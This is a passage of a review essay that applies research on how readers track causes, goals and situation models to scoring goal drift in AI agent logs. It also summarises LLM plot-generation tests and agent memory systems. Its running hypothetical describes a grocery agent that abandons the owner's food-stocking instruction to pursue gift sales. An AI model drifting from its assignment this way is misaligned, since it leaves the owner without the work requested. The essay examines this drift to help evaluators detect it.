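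These percentages are much higher than Fletcher and Bloom's, but they come from only 16 passages. With 16 data points, five measures unrelated to memory would explain a third of the variance on average. O'Brien and Myers warn that such results are unstable, and the second experiment reused the same passages. The comparison with other predictors is more convincing. Six measures that did not come from the causal map, including word length and reading time, explained 22% of the variance in the first experiment and 39% in the second, about what six unrelated measures would explain.

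Different causal scores also predicted different things. Retrieval time depended mainly on the length of the causal path to an item, while judged importance depended mainly on how many causal links the item had. An evaluator who borrows a causal score from this research therefore has to choose one based on what it is meant to predict.

### Films and novels

Fletcher and Bloom wrote or adapted their stories for the experiment, and the effect is smaller in material not designed this way. Lee and Chen showed ten short films to people in a brain scanner and asked them to retell the plots. Events with more and stronger causal links were more likely to appear in the retellings. The correlation was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variance. The finding replicated in an online experiment with 393 people and ten other films.

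Lee and Chen also used a program to compare written descriptions of the events for similarity of meaning. Events that resembled many others were better remembered too, with a correlation of 0.20. Each measure predicted recall even when they controlled for the other, so repeated people and places don't fully explain the causal effect.

In *Different kinds of causality in event cognition*, Parra and Radvansky (2026) reanalyzed earlier data on 29 short stories and four novels, including *Lord of the Flies* and *1984*. They separated each event's causes from its consequences, which earlier studies had counted together. Two researchers had scored the causal links, but Parra and Radvansky do not report how often the two scorers agreed. Many of the participants had read the novels years before, in high school.

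An event's consequences mattered more than its causes for whether readers remembered it. In the short stories, an event with one standard deviation more consequences had 1.66 times the odds of recall, which is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 62%. The same increase in causes raises recall from 50% to only 54%. For the novels, where people answered multiple-choice questions, both effects were smaller, and the difference between them disappeared in one of the three analyses. Parra and Radvansky suggest that readers think back to an event each time something follows from it. They add that events with many consequences, such as a fall from a bicycle, may also be more striking in themselves.

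The effect may not appear in every text. Pavias and colleagues had 92 children, teenagers and adults read a 202-word story about a mole who wants a shovel. Story elements with at least four causal links were not recalled significantly better than the rest in any age group. Adults remembered 59% of the well-connected elements and 52% of the others, while children aged 8 to 10 remembered 35% and 47%. The pattern did change significantly between childhood and adolescence, which Pavias and colleagues interpret as growing sensitivity to causal structure. But they tested only one story and analyzed only 19 of its elements, six of them with few links, so the null result may reflect this particular story more than readers in general.

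### Story grammars

In the 1970s, several psychologists proposed a rival to causal maps, in which stories have a grammar, much as sentences do. Just as a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a story consists of a setting and one or more episodes. A typical episode contains an event that starts things off, the character's response, an attempt, its consequence and a reaction. In *How Children Understand Stories*, Stein (1978) used this approach to describe the mental structures behind children's comprehension. In *Remembrance of things parsed*, Mandler and Johnson (1977) argued that people use such an outline to take in a story and to retrieve it later.

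A story grammar predicts how well readers will recall a statement from its category, such as setting or attempt, whereas a causal map uses what the statement leads to. These predictions can differ. In the original farmer story, the request to the cat is an attempt and the cat's refusal is its consequence. Both statements keep their categories in the version where the farmer gives up and the donkey goes in for the hay, but they lead to nothing further, so only the causal map predicts that readers will remember them less well in that version.

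Researchers first argued about whether story grammars were proper grammars. *An evaluation of story grammars* (Black and Wilensky, 1979) criticized them on formal and semantic grounds and recommended studying the content of stories instead. *A Re‐Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981) replied that Black and Wilensky had misapplied the theory of formal languages. These arguments could not settle what readers remember.

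*Children's and adults' memory for television stories* (1996) compared the accounts directly. Four-year-olds, six-year-olds and adults retold stories from *Sesame Street*, and the researchers classified each event by its number of causal links, whether it was on the causal chain, its grammatical category and its level in the story's hierarchy. Both causal features strongly influenced recall in all three groups, and their influence grew with age.

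Recall also depended on an event's category. Children tended to recall actions, while adults most often recalled goals and the events that gave rise to them. Adults were best at recalling events in the middle of the hierarchy, which were also causally more important. A model that ranks events by their height in the hierarchy would not have predicted this. The causal features look like the better predictors overall, but a map that ignores whether an event is a goal or an action would miss part of what adults remember.

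The recall patterns that researchers have cited in support of story grammars may also not be specific to stories. Other psychologists found much the same patterns when they showed people videotapes of an actor doing a practical task, such as setting up a slide projector. This is mildly encouraging for applying these methods to agents, because agent logs also record tasks.

### What the scores were tested against

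Psychologists have tested whether causal scores predict what readers recall, how fast they retrieve it, what they consider important and what they write next. The scores did so in many of these tests, most clearly on short texts that researchers had written or adapted. But none of the tests measured whether a character behaved consistently, and the stories gave researchers little reason to check. The farmer, for example, wants his donkey in the barn from the first sentence to the last, so the tests don't show whether the scores would distinguish him from a farmer who forgets the donkey halfway through and starts an unrelated task.

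The memory research predicts that someone who reads the grocery log will remember the mugs, which had many consequences, and forget the logo, which had none. This prediction doesn't depend on what the owner asked for, so it would be the same if the owner had asked for a gift shop.

Writers need little planning to produce causal links. In an experiment by van den Broek and colleagues, students continued stories one sentence at a time, without knowing where the story was going, and still causally linked 86% of their sentences to the one before. The prompt asked what happened next, which may have invited consequences. In a second experiment, 60 other students simply had to finish a set of short stories. In half of these stories, the last sentence gave background, and the latest event on the causal chain came just before it. For those stories, students linked 87% of their continuations to that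 event, compared with 22% to the background sentence.

When the researchers informally reviewed the continuations that judges had classed as causally unrelated to either sentence, they found that some were new actions that served the main character's overall goal. A count of links between neighbouring steps could likewise penalize an agent for actions that serve its goal. If the grocery's agent had reread its instructions in November and gone back to ordering milk, the order would have had no link to the gift sales just before it.

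## How do readers follow a character's goals?

A coder cannot tell from causal links alone that a return to milk in November would have put the grocery's agent back on its assignment. To give the agent credit for that, the coder also has to record the purpose of each step. Story researchers record purpose by mapping a character's goals, and they have tested how well readers keep track of those goals.

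### Goals, attempts and outcomes

Trabasso and his colleagues divided episodes into much the same parts as the story grammars did, including goals, attempts, outcomes and reactions. *When all children comprehend*, a paper on how children understand stories, defines a goal as a desire that motivates later actions, such as a boy's wish to eat. If he makes a sandwich to satisfy that wish, that is an attempt. The outcome may be a success or a failure, and a character may also abandon a goal or take it up again.

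Goals can serve other goals. The farmer wants his donkey in the barn. He wants the dog to bark to scare the donkey inside, he wants the cat to scratch the dog to make it bark, and he wants the cat angry so that she might scratch. A main goal and the subgoals under it form a goal hierarchy. The farmer forms his goals from the top down and achieves them from the bottom up, when the cat gets angry and scratches the dog, the dog barks, and the donkey jumps into the barn.

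Some stories present goals one after another instead of nesting them like this. *The Achievement of Global Coherence through Local Causal Inferences in Narrative Comprehension* (Trabasso, 1986) describes stories with a transition network, a diagram of the moves a story can make from one part of an episode to the next. The network is recursive, so an episode can contain another complete episode. Pedro's story from the causal-chain research has this nested form, since he can't afford the phone and takes a delivery job to pay for it. In a successive version, he might buy the phone at once and then take the job to save for a holiday. Most of the events would be the same, but the deliveries would no longer help him get the phone.

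Trabasso used two such stories, with nearly identical content, in a study of 757 pupils in grades 3 to 12. The pupils rated how important each statement was to the whole story. They understood the relations between statements within an episode at a younger age than the relations between episodes. Similarly, an annotator who can explain each week of an agent's log may find it harder to explain how the weeks fit together.

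A goal's height in the hierarchy does not seem to matter much by itself. Van den Broek and Trabasso (1986) wrote versions of a story in which the same goal was either a main goal or a subgoal, and checked whether readers included it in their summaries. Readers did not leave the goal out just because it was a subgoal. A coder who ranks an agent's goals therefore needs to consider what each goal led to as well as its height in the hierarchy.

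### Which goals stay in mind?

In a nested story, the main goal remains unmet while the character works on something else. Readers who follow the hierarchy of goals should keep the unmet goal available and let go of goals the character has achieved. Suh and Trabasso (1993) tested this by analyzing the causal structure of stories, having people talk aloud while reading, and measuring how readily readers recognized earlier material. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), who reviewed this research, report that information about a failed goal was more available to readers than information about a completed one.

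In a companion paper, Trabasso and Suh (1993) report that readers commenting aloud connected actions to distant causes where the causal analysis had predicted they would. The comments also predicted how long other sentences took to read, how coherent people found the stories and what they remembered.

Lutz and Radvansky (1997) studied how available a goal remains to readers after the character achieves it. According to Zwaan and Radvansky, completed goals were less available than failed ones but more available than neutral details. They attribute this to the completed goal remaining part of the causal chain that holds the story together.

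Readers can follow a goal without thinking about it continuously. In *Accessibility of Information About Goals During the Processing of Narrative Texts* (Dopkins, Klin and Myers, 1993), people read about a character who begins an investigation to catch a thief and later has the purser brought to his office. Just after the sentence about the purser, the thief was more accessible in readers' minds than in a control condition. Readers seem to have recalled the thief when they read about the purser, much as a reader connects "she" with a woman mentioned earlier. Further experiments suggested that they had not simply kept the thief in mind since the investigation began.

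Fletcher and Bloom also fit their recall data best without assuming that readers hold the current goal in short-term memory. These results are compatible with Suh and Trabasso's if readers can easily retrieve an unmet goal. Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that readers store the goal in long-term memory and keep only a cue to it in working memory.

Texts often don't state a character's goal. According to Zwaan and Radvansky, readers infer the goal behind an action more readily than the smaller actions it involves. In their example, people who read that Roger went to the grocery store infer that he wanted to buy groceries, but not that he drove there. *Inferred goals in narratives* (2003) reports reading times, recall and eye movements for people reading passages that either stated a goal or only implied it. Readers inferred the implied goals as they read and then treated them like stated ones.

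### More than one character

Many stories have several characters with their own goals. Richards and Singer (2001), in *Representation of Complex Goal Structures in Narrative Comprehension*, wrote stories in which two characters each had to complete a subgoal before they could achieve a joint goal. The first character either succeeded or failed at their subgoal, and the second character always succeeded. The second character then attempted the joint goal, in a passage that did not mention the first character's subgoal.

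Readers took longer to read this passage if the first subgoal had succeeded, and they recognized a word representing that subgoal faster. Richards and Singer concluded that readers had paused to connect the two completed subgoals. In many other experiments, readers slow down when something doesn't fit, so reading time alone can't show whether a reader has found a problem or has connected parts of the story.

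In a study using films, twenty students watched the James Bond film *Moonraker* and twenty others watched *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan*, pausing the tape whenever they thought the characters' situation had changed. The researchers had marked the shots in which something prompted a character to act, the character began to pursue a goal, or the attempt ended. Viewers were more likely to pause at all three kinds of shot for Bond, Captain Kirk and Kirk's enemy Khan. For Bond's enemies, who mostly appear in only one or two scenes each, viewers were more likely to pause only at shots in which the character began to pursue a goal.

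Another 20 viewers wrote descriptions of scenes from the films. They mentioned Bond in 57% of their clauses and his enemies in 31%, but mentioned Kirk (39%) and Khan (43%) about equally often. The researchers concluded that viewers follow the goals of characters who are central to the plot, whether heroes or villains. However, the shots marked for Bond's enemies explained almost as much of the variation in pauses as those marked for Bond (15% and 17%), which fits this conclusion less well. The researchers suggest that the enemies' first moves mattered because they put Bond in danger.

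In the grocery log, the agent is the main character and the owner is a minor one who gives instructions and does not appear again until December. If annotators read logs the way these viewers watched films, they will follow the agent's goals closely but may lose track of the owner's.

### Do readers look for distant goals?

In the 1990s, psychologists disagreed about how routinely readers infer characters' goals. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso set out the constructionist view in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*. In this view, readers search for meaning by trying to build a representation that is coherent locally and globally, and to explain why characters act as they do. Since a character's higher goals explain actions, readers should routinely infer them, even if the relevant goal appeared many pages earlier.

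McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) proposed the minimalist hypothesis instead. They argued that readers automatically make only the inferences that are based on easily available information or needed to make neighbouring statements cohere. Readers can build on these inferences when they have a purpose for doing so. In Tapiero's comparison of the two theories, readers under the minimalist hypothesis look for global coherence only when local coherence fails.

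The two theories differ most clearly when an action makes sense in its immediate context but also bears on a goal from much earlier. In the constructionist theory, readers connect the action to that goal, while in the minimalist theory they have no need to unless the goal comes to mind easily.

Some of the argument was about definitions. *Minimal or Global Inference During Reading* (Singer et al., 1994) criticized how minimalists had defined their position. *Minimalism versus constructionism* called the choice a false dichotomy, partly because readers often need the constructionists' kind of inference to connect even two neighbouring sentences. Minimalists objected that most of the evidence for richer inferences came from situations where readers may have been making a special effort. This is a reasonable worry about talk-aloud experiments, since people who have to comment on every sentence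 may explain more than they otherwise would.

*Superordinate Goal Inferences* (Long and Golding, 1993) partly answers this objection. Readers saw text in rapid succession on a screen, and good comprehenders inferred the goal behind an action within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for a deliberate strategy. Poor comprehenders showed no reliable sign of the inference, so it may be routine only for skilled readers.

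Readers can miss a conflict with a character's earlier goal. *Resonance, contextual overlap and goal reactivation* (Jovet, Légal and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments that Albrecht and Myers published in 1995. People read about a character who did or did not achieve a goal. After several sentences about something else, the character behaved as if the goal had been achieved. When it had not been, readers slowed down only if the text had just repeated a detail from the earlier scene, such as a leather chair. In a later experiment, Albrecht and Myers found that a less specific reminder ("chair") also slowed readers down, but one sentence later.

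Albrecht and Myers's findings support a third theory, in which readers recall earlier material without searching for it. The current text automatically activates earlier material that shares features with it, useful or not. Readers recall a goal if something in the current sentence resembles the scene where the goal appeared. Richards and Singer's results are a problem for a strong version of this theory, because their key passage had no such overlap with the first subgoal, yet readers seem to have retrieved that subgoal anyway.

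Jovet and colleagues then found that even a reminder of a goal may not be enough to slow readers down when a character neglects it. In one of their eight texts, a student called Nicolas has to finish ten revision sheets that day. He goes to band practice, comes home, pushes aside a blue file or some index cards, and plays computer games for two hours. The file and the cards are reminders because both appeared in the earlier scene in which he was revising. The 44 readers took no longer over those passages when Nicolas still had sheets to write than when he had finished them. In a second experiment, 40 people did mental arithmetic instead of reading about the band practice. They averaged 4.3 seconds on the key sentence when the goal was unmet and 3.9 seconds when it was met, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Perhaps readers remembered the goal but did not slow down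 because it is easy to understand why a student would play games instead of revising.

The two sets of findings may differ because the readers had different reasons to look back. When an action is unexplained, readers wonder why the character did it, and the answer is often a goal. Nicolas's games need no explanation, so readers have no reason to think back to the revision sheets. The grocery's October note is more like the games, because it follows from the success of the mugs and contains no reminder of the January instructions. People annotating a log for goal consistency should therefore keep the instructions in view throughout, rather than rely on noticing a conflict.

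### A formal rule from story planning

Programs that generate stories don't have a reader's sense of what a character would do, so their designers had to write a rule for it. Riedl and Young wanted to exclude stories such as one in which a princess kills the king and locks herself in the tower for no reason. They required every deliberate action to be part of a plan for a goal that the character holds at that point.

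Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories*, restate the rule in terms of a "commitment frame". This is a series of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ by one character c, who intends to bring about a state G throughout. It has to meet three conditions:

- An earlier event gave c the intention to bring about G.
- The last action, aₙ, brings about G.
- A path of causal links leads from each of the other actions to aₙ.

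A story is intentional if every deliberate action in it belongs to at least one such frame. The princess fails the first condition because nothing in the story gives her a reason to kill anyone.

A causal link has a narrower meaning here than in the psychologists' networks. It exists only if one action creates a condition that a later action requires. The farmer's request to the cat is on the causal chain of his story, but it supplied nothing the dog needed to bark, so it has no place in a successful frame. Ware and colleagues later extended the method to cover such failures by letting plans include steps that a character intended but never carried out. These steps justify the ones before them, so the request to the cat now belongs to a plan that was cut short.

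Wang and Kreminski used the rule to test language models. They asked six models to write plots from a fixed list of actions and checked the results with a logic program called a solver. The first story, in which a secret agent has to collect a gun and a key and kill a mastermind, requires only that each step be possible. In the second, a king must use a magic lamp to win Princess Jasmine. Only his knight Aladdin can take the lamp from the dragon that has it, so the king has to pass on his goals by giving orders. The third, a Western, also requires a conflict between characters' plans. The table gives the number of valid plots in 30 attempts.

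| Model | Secret agent: possible steps | Aladdin: steps with a motive | Western: motives and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

The Aladdin plot takes at least 12 steps and the secret-agent plot takes seven, but length doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's o1 also did much better on a secret-agent problem than on an Aladdin problem of similar size. Most of its failed Aladdin plots were causally sound. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it seems threatening, then takes the lamp and casts a spell with no reason to do either. The model often supplied motives that nothing in the plot had established, although the prompt told it not to.

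These models are several generations old, so the success rates are out of date. The useful result for agent evaluation is that a program can check causal soundness and motivation separately, and that a plot can pass one check and fail the other. For these checks, the solver needs a complete list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each. Someone could write such a list for a simulated shop, but it would be very hard to write one for an agent with a web browser and an e-mail account.

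The rule accepts any new goal that has a cause, so the grocery agent's gift business would pass. To check goal consistency, an evaluator would have to accept only goals that come from the owner's instructions or serve them.

### Scores based on goals

This research suggests three scores for a trajectory. Psychologists developed the underlying categories to study readers, so researchers would still need to test whether the scores can be used to identify agents that stray from their assignments.

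Share of actions without a goal = actions that serve no goal / all actions

Share of subgoals left open = subgoals never closed / subgoals opened

Return rate = interruptions after which the agent resumes the main goal / all interruptions

A subgoal is closed if the agent achieves it or gives it up to serve the main goal. An interruption is a setback that makes the agent turn from the main goal to something else.

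The grocery's owner, for example, assigned two goals, to keep everyday food on the shelves and to make a profit. A coder might list six subgoals under them.

| Subgoal | Assigned goal it serves | Opened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what sells | Food and profit | January | Achieved in January |
| Stock milk, bread and eggs | Food and profit | January | Achieved in March |
| Find another wholesaler | Food and profit | February | Achieved in February |
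| Repair the fridge | Food and profit | July | Never closed |
| Fill the empty shelf | Profit | July | Achieved in July |
| Sell more gifts | Profit | September | Achieved in December |

Seven of the ten steps in the log are actions by the agent. The other three, the arrival of the groceries, the broken fridge and the holiday sales, are things that happen to the shop. Of the seven actions, only the logo serves no goal, which gives a share of 1/7, or 14%. A lenient coder who counts the logo as marketing would get zero.

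This score doesn't show the agent's change of direction, because even the decision to stop ordering food serves the profit goal. Counting actions separately for each of the two assigned goals is more informative. Six of the seven actions serve the profit goal, but only three serve the food goal, and all three come before March. In the full log, routine milk orders would continue until October and then stop.

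One of the six subgoals (17%), the fridge repair, stays open. The assigned goal of keeping food on the shelves has to be coded differently because it can never be completed. The farmer is finished once the donkey is in the barn, but the shop needs milk every day. For a goal like this, a coder can record the periods in which the agent kept it up. Here, the goal lapses in October.

Two setbacks interrupt the food supply. After the failed order in January, the agent finds another wholesaler and food arrives. After the fridge breaks down in July, the agent fills the shelf with mugs and never gets the fridge repaired. It returns to supplying food after one of the two setbacks, so the return rate is 50%. Two interruptions are too few for that rate to mean much, but a log of thousands of steps would contain many more.

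A high return rate does not guarantee progress. When Wang and Kreminski had GPT-4o choose one action at a time on larger maps, its secret agent sometimes headed for the gun, switched to the key and then went back for the gun, without achieving its objectives. A coder would also need to check the open subgoals to catch this.

Coders also have to decide when a new goal begins, which readers seem to do fairly naturally. In *The role of character goals and changes in body position*, people who divided picture stories into events were more likely to mark a boundary where the text signalled a change in the characters' goals. An evaluator could divide a long log at such points and map the goals in each part.

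An agent may also act on a goal it has already achieved, for example by ordering the same milk twice. *Readers' Responses When Characters Act on Completed Goals* suggests that readers make sense of such actions by considering what the character believes about the goal. A coder can check the agent's notes to see what it believed about the goal. If the first order is missing from the notes, the second is a failure of memory rather than a change of goal.

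But the notes are a poor source for the list of assigned goals. A coder who took the grocery's main goal from the October note would treat the fridge repair as a subgoal the agent had sensibly given up, and the share of subgoals left open would fall from 17% to zero.

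## What does a situation model track besides cause?

Readers keep track of when and where events happen and who takes part, as well as causes and goals. Psychologists call the result a situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes rather than of its wording.

### Wording, propositions and situation

Until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists assumed that understanding a text meant building a mental copy of it. In *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) credit two 1983 books with changing this view, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Van Dijk and Kintsch kept the idea that readers represent a text as words and as propositions, but added that readers also represent the situation the text describes.

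An experiment from 1972 shows why the extra level is needed. Some people heard that turtles were sitting on a log while a fish swam beneath "them". In a later memory test, many thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles were beside the log rarely made this mistake. Changing "them" to "it" alters the wording and the propositions equally in both cases. But a fish that swims beneath turtles on a log also swims beneath the log, so for the first group the two sentences describe the same situation.

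A situation model, like coherence, requires more than ties between sentences. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a text in which two Danish fishmongers fight, one of them has a cousin in prison, and his wife has lost her bathing cap and double-parked her car. Each sentence refers to something in the one before, but a reader cannot form a picture of what is going on.

Building a situation model takes knowledge of the subject. In one study, third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42%. It also depends on the reader's task. People normally infer that someone unhappy with his dental health phones the dentist for an appointment, but people asked to proofread did not. Annotators who check a log one entry at a time for errors may read more like proofreaders than like story readers.

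### Five dimensions of an event

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed a model of how readers connect events in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995). In their event-indexing model, a reader files each event under five headings, or indexes. Two events are easier to connect the more indexes they share. Cardona-Rivera, Cassell and colleagues, in *Indexter*, turn the model into yes-or-no criteria:

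- **Time:** the events fall in the same time frame, with no explicit jump between them.
- **Space:** they happen in the same area.
- **Protagonist:** both involve the main character.
- **Causality:** the earlier event was necessary in the circumstances for the later one, directly or through other events.
- **Intentionality:** both belong to the same plan for reaching a goal.

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser tested the model by having people group verbs from stories they had read. The more indexes two events shared, the more likely people were to group their verbs together, and the increase was almost linear. Each of the five dimensions helped predict the groupings even after the researchers accounted for features of the text and for how closely the verbs were related in general.

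Reading times support part of the model. According to Zwaan and Radvansky, readers slow down at a jump in time and at an event with no causal connection to what came before. The delays add up, so readers take longer on an event with both breaks than on an event with one. People also rated a sentence as fitting better with the preceding text when its event overlapped with earlier events on more dimensions.

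The evidence that readers track space is weaker. Readers who have memorized a map of a building can follow a character through it in some detail, but readers seldom track places that closely unless researchers tell them to. They do pay attention to a location when it might matter causally. In one experiment, readers recognized the word "pushpin" faster if the heroine was in danger of stepping on one.

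The model leaves out some things that an evaluator of agents would need. Zwaan and Radvansky point out that it does not record the order of events, the direction of a causal link or the hierarchy of goals. It also treats the dimensions as independent, although readers often use one to work out another. For example, if a text says that John fell and then mentions that he stepped on a banana peel, readers infer that he stepped on the peel first because it caused the fall.

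### Scoring the continuity of a log

The model suggests a simple score. For each pair of neighbouring events, a coder counts the dimensions on which they differ. If b is the number of breaks, then

Continuity = 1 − b / 5

Each neighbouring pair scores from 0, if it shares none of the five indexes, to 1, if it shares all five. The score for the whole log is the average over these pairs.

Three steps from the grocery serve as an example: the first box of mugs in July, the bigger mug order in September and the new priority in October. The coder must first decide what counts as the same time and place. Here, events share a time index if they happen in the same month, and a space index if the agent uses the same tool for them.

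| Dimension | Mugs → bigger mug order | Bigger mug order → new priority |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Break: July to September | Break: September to October |
| Space | Same: the ordering system | Break: from the ordering system to the notes |
| Protagonist | Same: the agent | Same: the agent |
| Causality | Linked: the mugs sold out | Linked: gifts became a larger part of the business |
| Intentionality | Break: from filling a shelf to selling more gifts | Same: selling more gifts |
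| Continuity | 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 | 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 |

The decision to stop ordering food gets the same score as an order for mugs. If the coder had counted the whole shop as one place, the decision would score 0.8 and look like the smoother of the two transitions.

Other pairs in the log score much lower, although the agent did nothing wrong between them. The unused logo in May and the broken fridge in July differ on all five dimensions, so their continuity is 0. A fridge can break down at any time, so the low score only means that the log has switched to something new.

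Returning to the assignment would also score badly. If the agent followed its October note by ordering milk in November, the order would share only the protagonist with the note and would score 0.2. By this measure, going back to selling food would be a worse disruption than giving it up.

Part of the problem comes from comparing only neighbouring events. In Zwaan and Radvansky's version of the model, readers compare a new event with whatever earlier material is relevant, which depends on the dimension. For time, it is usually the most recent event. For intentionality, it may be a much earlier goal that the character has not yet reached. If the coder compares the November milk order with the January instructions, the break in intentionality disappears and the score rises to 0.4. The coder would still miss the October note unless they checked the food and profit goals separately.

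### When a break is only a change of scene

Readers update their situation models often, because stories often change scene. Richter and Singer (2017) contrast updates prompted by a scene change, such as "Three days later", with updates prompted by a contradiction, as when a character readers know to be vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. Only the contradiction gives readers reason to suspect a mistake, but counting breaks doesn't distinguish the two.

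Readers' response to a jump in time is also a poor measure of how serious the jump is. In a 1996 study by Zwaan, people read stories that continued a moment, an hour or a day later. Earlier events were harder to retrieve from memory when the story jumped ahead an hour than when it jumped ahead a moment, even if the characters were still at the same reception. A jump of a day had no reliable further effect. An agent that waits an hour for a delivery leaves a similar gap in its log, and the gap is harmless.

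Theories of comprehension also distinguish small updates to a situation model from large ones. *Starting from scratch and building brick by brick in comprehension* explains that a reader might change a single dimension of the model or abandon it and build another. When the grocery's agent switches from its ordering system to its notes, a reader needs to make only a small update. A new supplier contract after a failed order might require a larger update, though the contract serves the same goal.

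These divisions affect what people remember. Smith, Kurby and Bailey (2023), in *Events shape long-term memory for story information*, report that readers link information from the same event more strongly in memory than information from different events. This is another reason annotators may miss links that span several months of a log.

### When an action contradicts something earlier

The example of the vegetarian and the hamburger comes from experiments by Albrecht and O'Brien (1993). *Individual differences in updating information during reading* (Steiner, 2011) reproduces one of their passages, in which a woman called Mary waits for a friend at a restaurant. In one version she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, in another she loves junk food, and a third describes the restaurant instead of her diet. Her friend then arrives, they chat for half an hour, they call the waiter,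 and Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. Readers took longer to read her order when she was a vegetarian, even though it follows naturally from the waiter's arrival in every version.

Readers might not notice such a contradiction in an agent's log. Only six sentences separate Mary's diet from her order, and a cheeseburger is a strong reminder that she doesn't eat meat. The grocery's October note has no such reminder. Readers of the story about Nicolas and his revision did not slow down even with a reminder.

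Later experiments show that readers may also slow down when the text has already resolved the contradiction. O'Brien and colleagues (1998) added a version in which Mary's friend had only joked that she was a vegetarian. Readers were faster than when Mary really was one, but still slower than when she loved junk food. Rapp and Kendeou, in *Revising what readers know*, treat this as a failure by readers to revise what they learned earlier in the text. In a 2010 study, a tree's owners decided to keep it, but had to cut it down after lightning struck it. Readers still slowed down when they read that only a stump remained.

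An annotator might therefore find the October note odd even if the grocery's owner had written in September that she now wanted a gift shop. A sense that something doesn't fit is a reason to check the instructions, but it isn't evidence of goal drift.

An explanation can remove the hesitation. Steiner describes a study in which readers no longer slowed down if the text had spent several sentences on how a character had changed. Rapp and Kendeou found that a single sentence could be enough if it gave a cause. In one of their stories, Albert's shoes are under candy wrappers and dirty laundry, which suggests that he is sloppy, until the reader learns that he moved in only yesterday. In two of Steiner's own experiments, skilled readers used such causes, while less skilled readers still hesitated over the outdated information.

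This helps someone read a story, but it could mislead someone evaluating an agent. If annotators respond as Steiner's skilled readers did, they may find the grocery's new priority acceptable because the mugs succeeded.

### A computer model of a reader's memory

The five yes-or-no criteria come from Indexter, a model that uses the indexes to predict which earlier events a story will bring back to mind. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues built it on Riedl and Young's story plans, which already record causal links and characters' intentions, and added missing information such as an explicit time frame for each action.

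When a new event occurs, the program finds the earlier events that share any of its indexes. Those events become more salient, meaning easier for the audience to recall. Suppose a story has ten events and only the first and tenth belong to the same causal chain. The model predicts that the tenth event will make the first more salient than the eight in between.

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues call the work preliminary, the first of four stages. The second is to test its predictions. If the predictions hold up, a similar program might suggest to annotators which earlier entries to reread at each step. For a November milk order, it would suggest the January instructions because both concern the plan to stock food. But salience, like the causal scores, predicts what people remember, not whether the agent kept to its assignment.

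### Two memory systems for agents

Two systems from 2026 organize an agent's own memory in a similar way. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of retrieving text that looks relevant but comes from the wrong context. For example, an agent planning a trip may discuss the price of the same hotel for Monday and again for Tuesday. If it later searches its history for text that resembles "hotel price", it may retrieve the price for the wrong day.

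Their system, STITCH, uses a language model to attach three labels to every step:

- **Thematic scope** is the goal that the current stretch of work serves, such as planning the second day. It stays the same until the model detects a change of goal.
- **Event type** is the kind of action, such as comparing or booking.
- **Key entity types** are the kinds of information involved, such as prices or ratings.

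STITCH also replaces vague references like "it" with the name of what they refer to. When a question comes in, a language model chooses the labels that a useful memory should have. STITCH then ranks the stored steps by how many of these labels they match and uses similarity of meaning only to break ties.

Yang and colleagues tested it on CAME-Bench, a set of artificial travel-planning sessions and debates they wrote for the purpose. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a system gives wrong answers or leaves out right ones. Length is in tokens, the word fragments a language model processes.

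| Average length | Questions | STITCH | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 tokens | 144 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 137,000 tokens | 168 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 408,000 tokens | 61 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The advantage grows with trajectory length, though the longest set contains only two trajectories. Yang and colleagues also designed the benchmark around the kind of confusion STITCH is meant to prevent. On LoCoMo, an existing test of conversational memory, STITCH answered 70% of questions correctly, while GPT-5-mini answered 81% by reading the whole conversation.

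Removing the goal label lowered the score on the longest set the most, from 0.59 to 0.21, compared with 0.27 without event types and 0.46 without entity types. This fits the psychologists' view that goals make a story coherent. But the label would not help the grocery's owner, because it records whatever goal the agent is pursuing at the time. In October, STITCH could correctly change the label from "food supply" to "gift sales" without indicating that anything was wrong.

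*Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Peng and Wang, 2026) focuses more on the original assignment. Its system stores what the agent observes as small units, each linked to the action that produced it. Before every decision, it searches this store twice, once for material related to the task and once for material related to the latest step. It then sorts the results under the exact requirements in the instructions and shows the agent a summary of limited length. For the grocery, one heading might be the instruction to keep everyday food on the shelves.

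The word "consistency" in the name could be misleading. The lines in the graph connect units that have similar meanings or come from the same source, so they are not causal links. The system files a unit under a requirement only if the action behind it was declared to serve that requirement, and does not check whether the agent has met it.

Wang and colleagues compared the system with ReAct, a standard method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting. They used two language models and three benchmarks, which cover shopping and travel planning, searching a fixed collection of documents, and repairing software. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

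| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-luna: ReAct | GPT-5.6-luna: graph | DeepSeek-v4-flash: ReAct | DeepSeek-v4-flash: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPlanning | 10.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 62.4 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 62.7 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 60.3 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Average | 44.5 | 50.2 | 43.8 | 45.9 |

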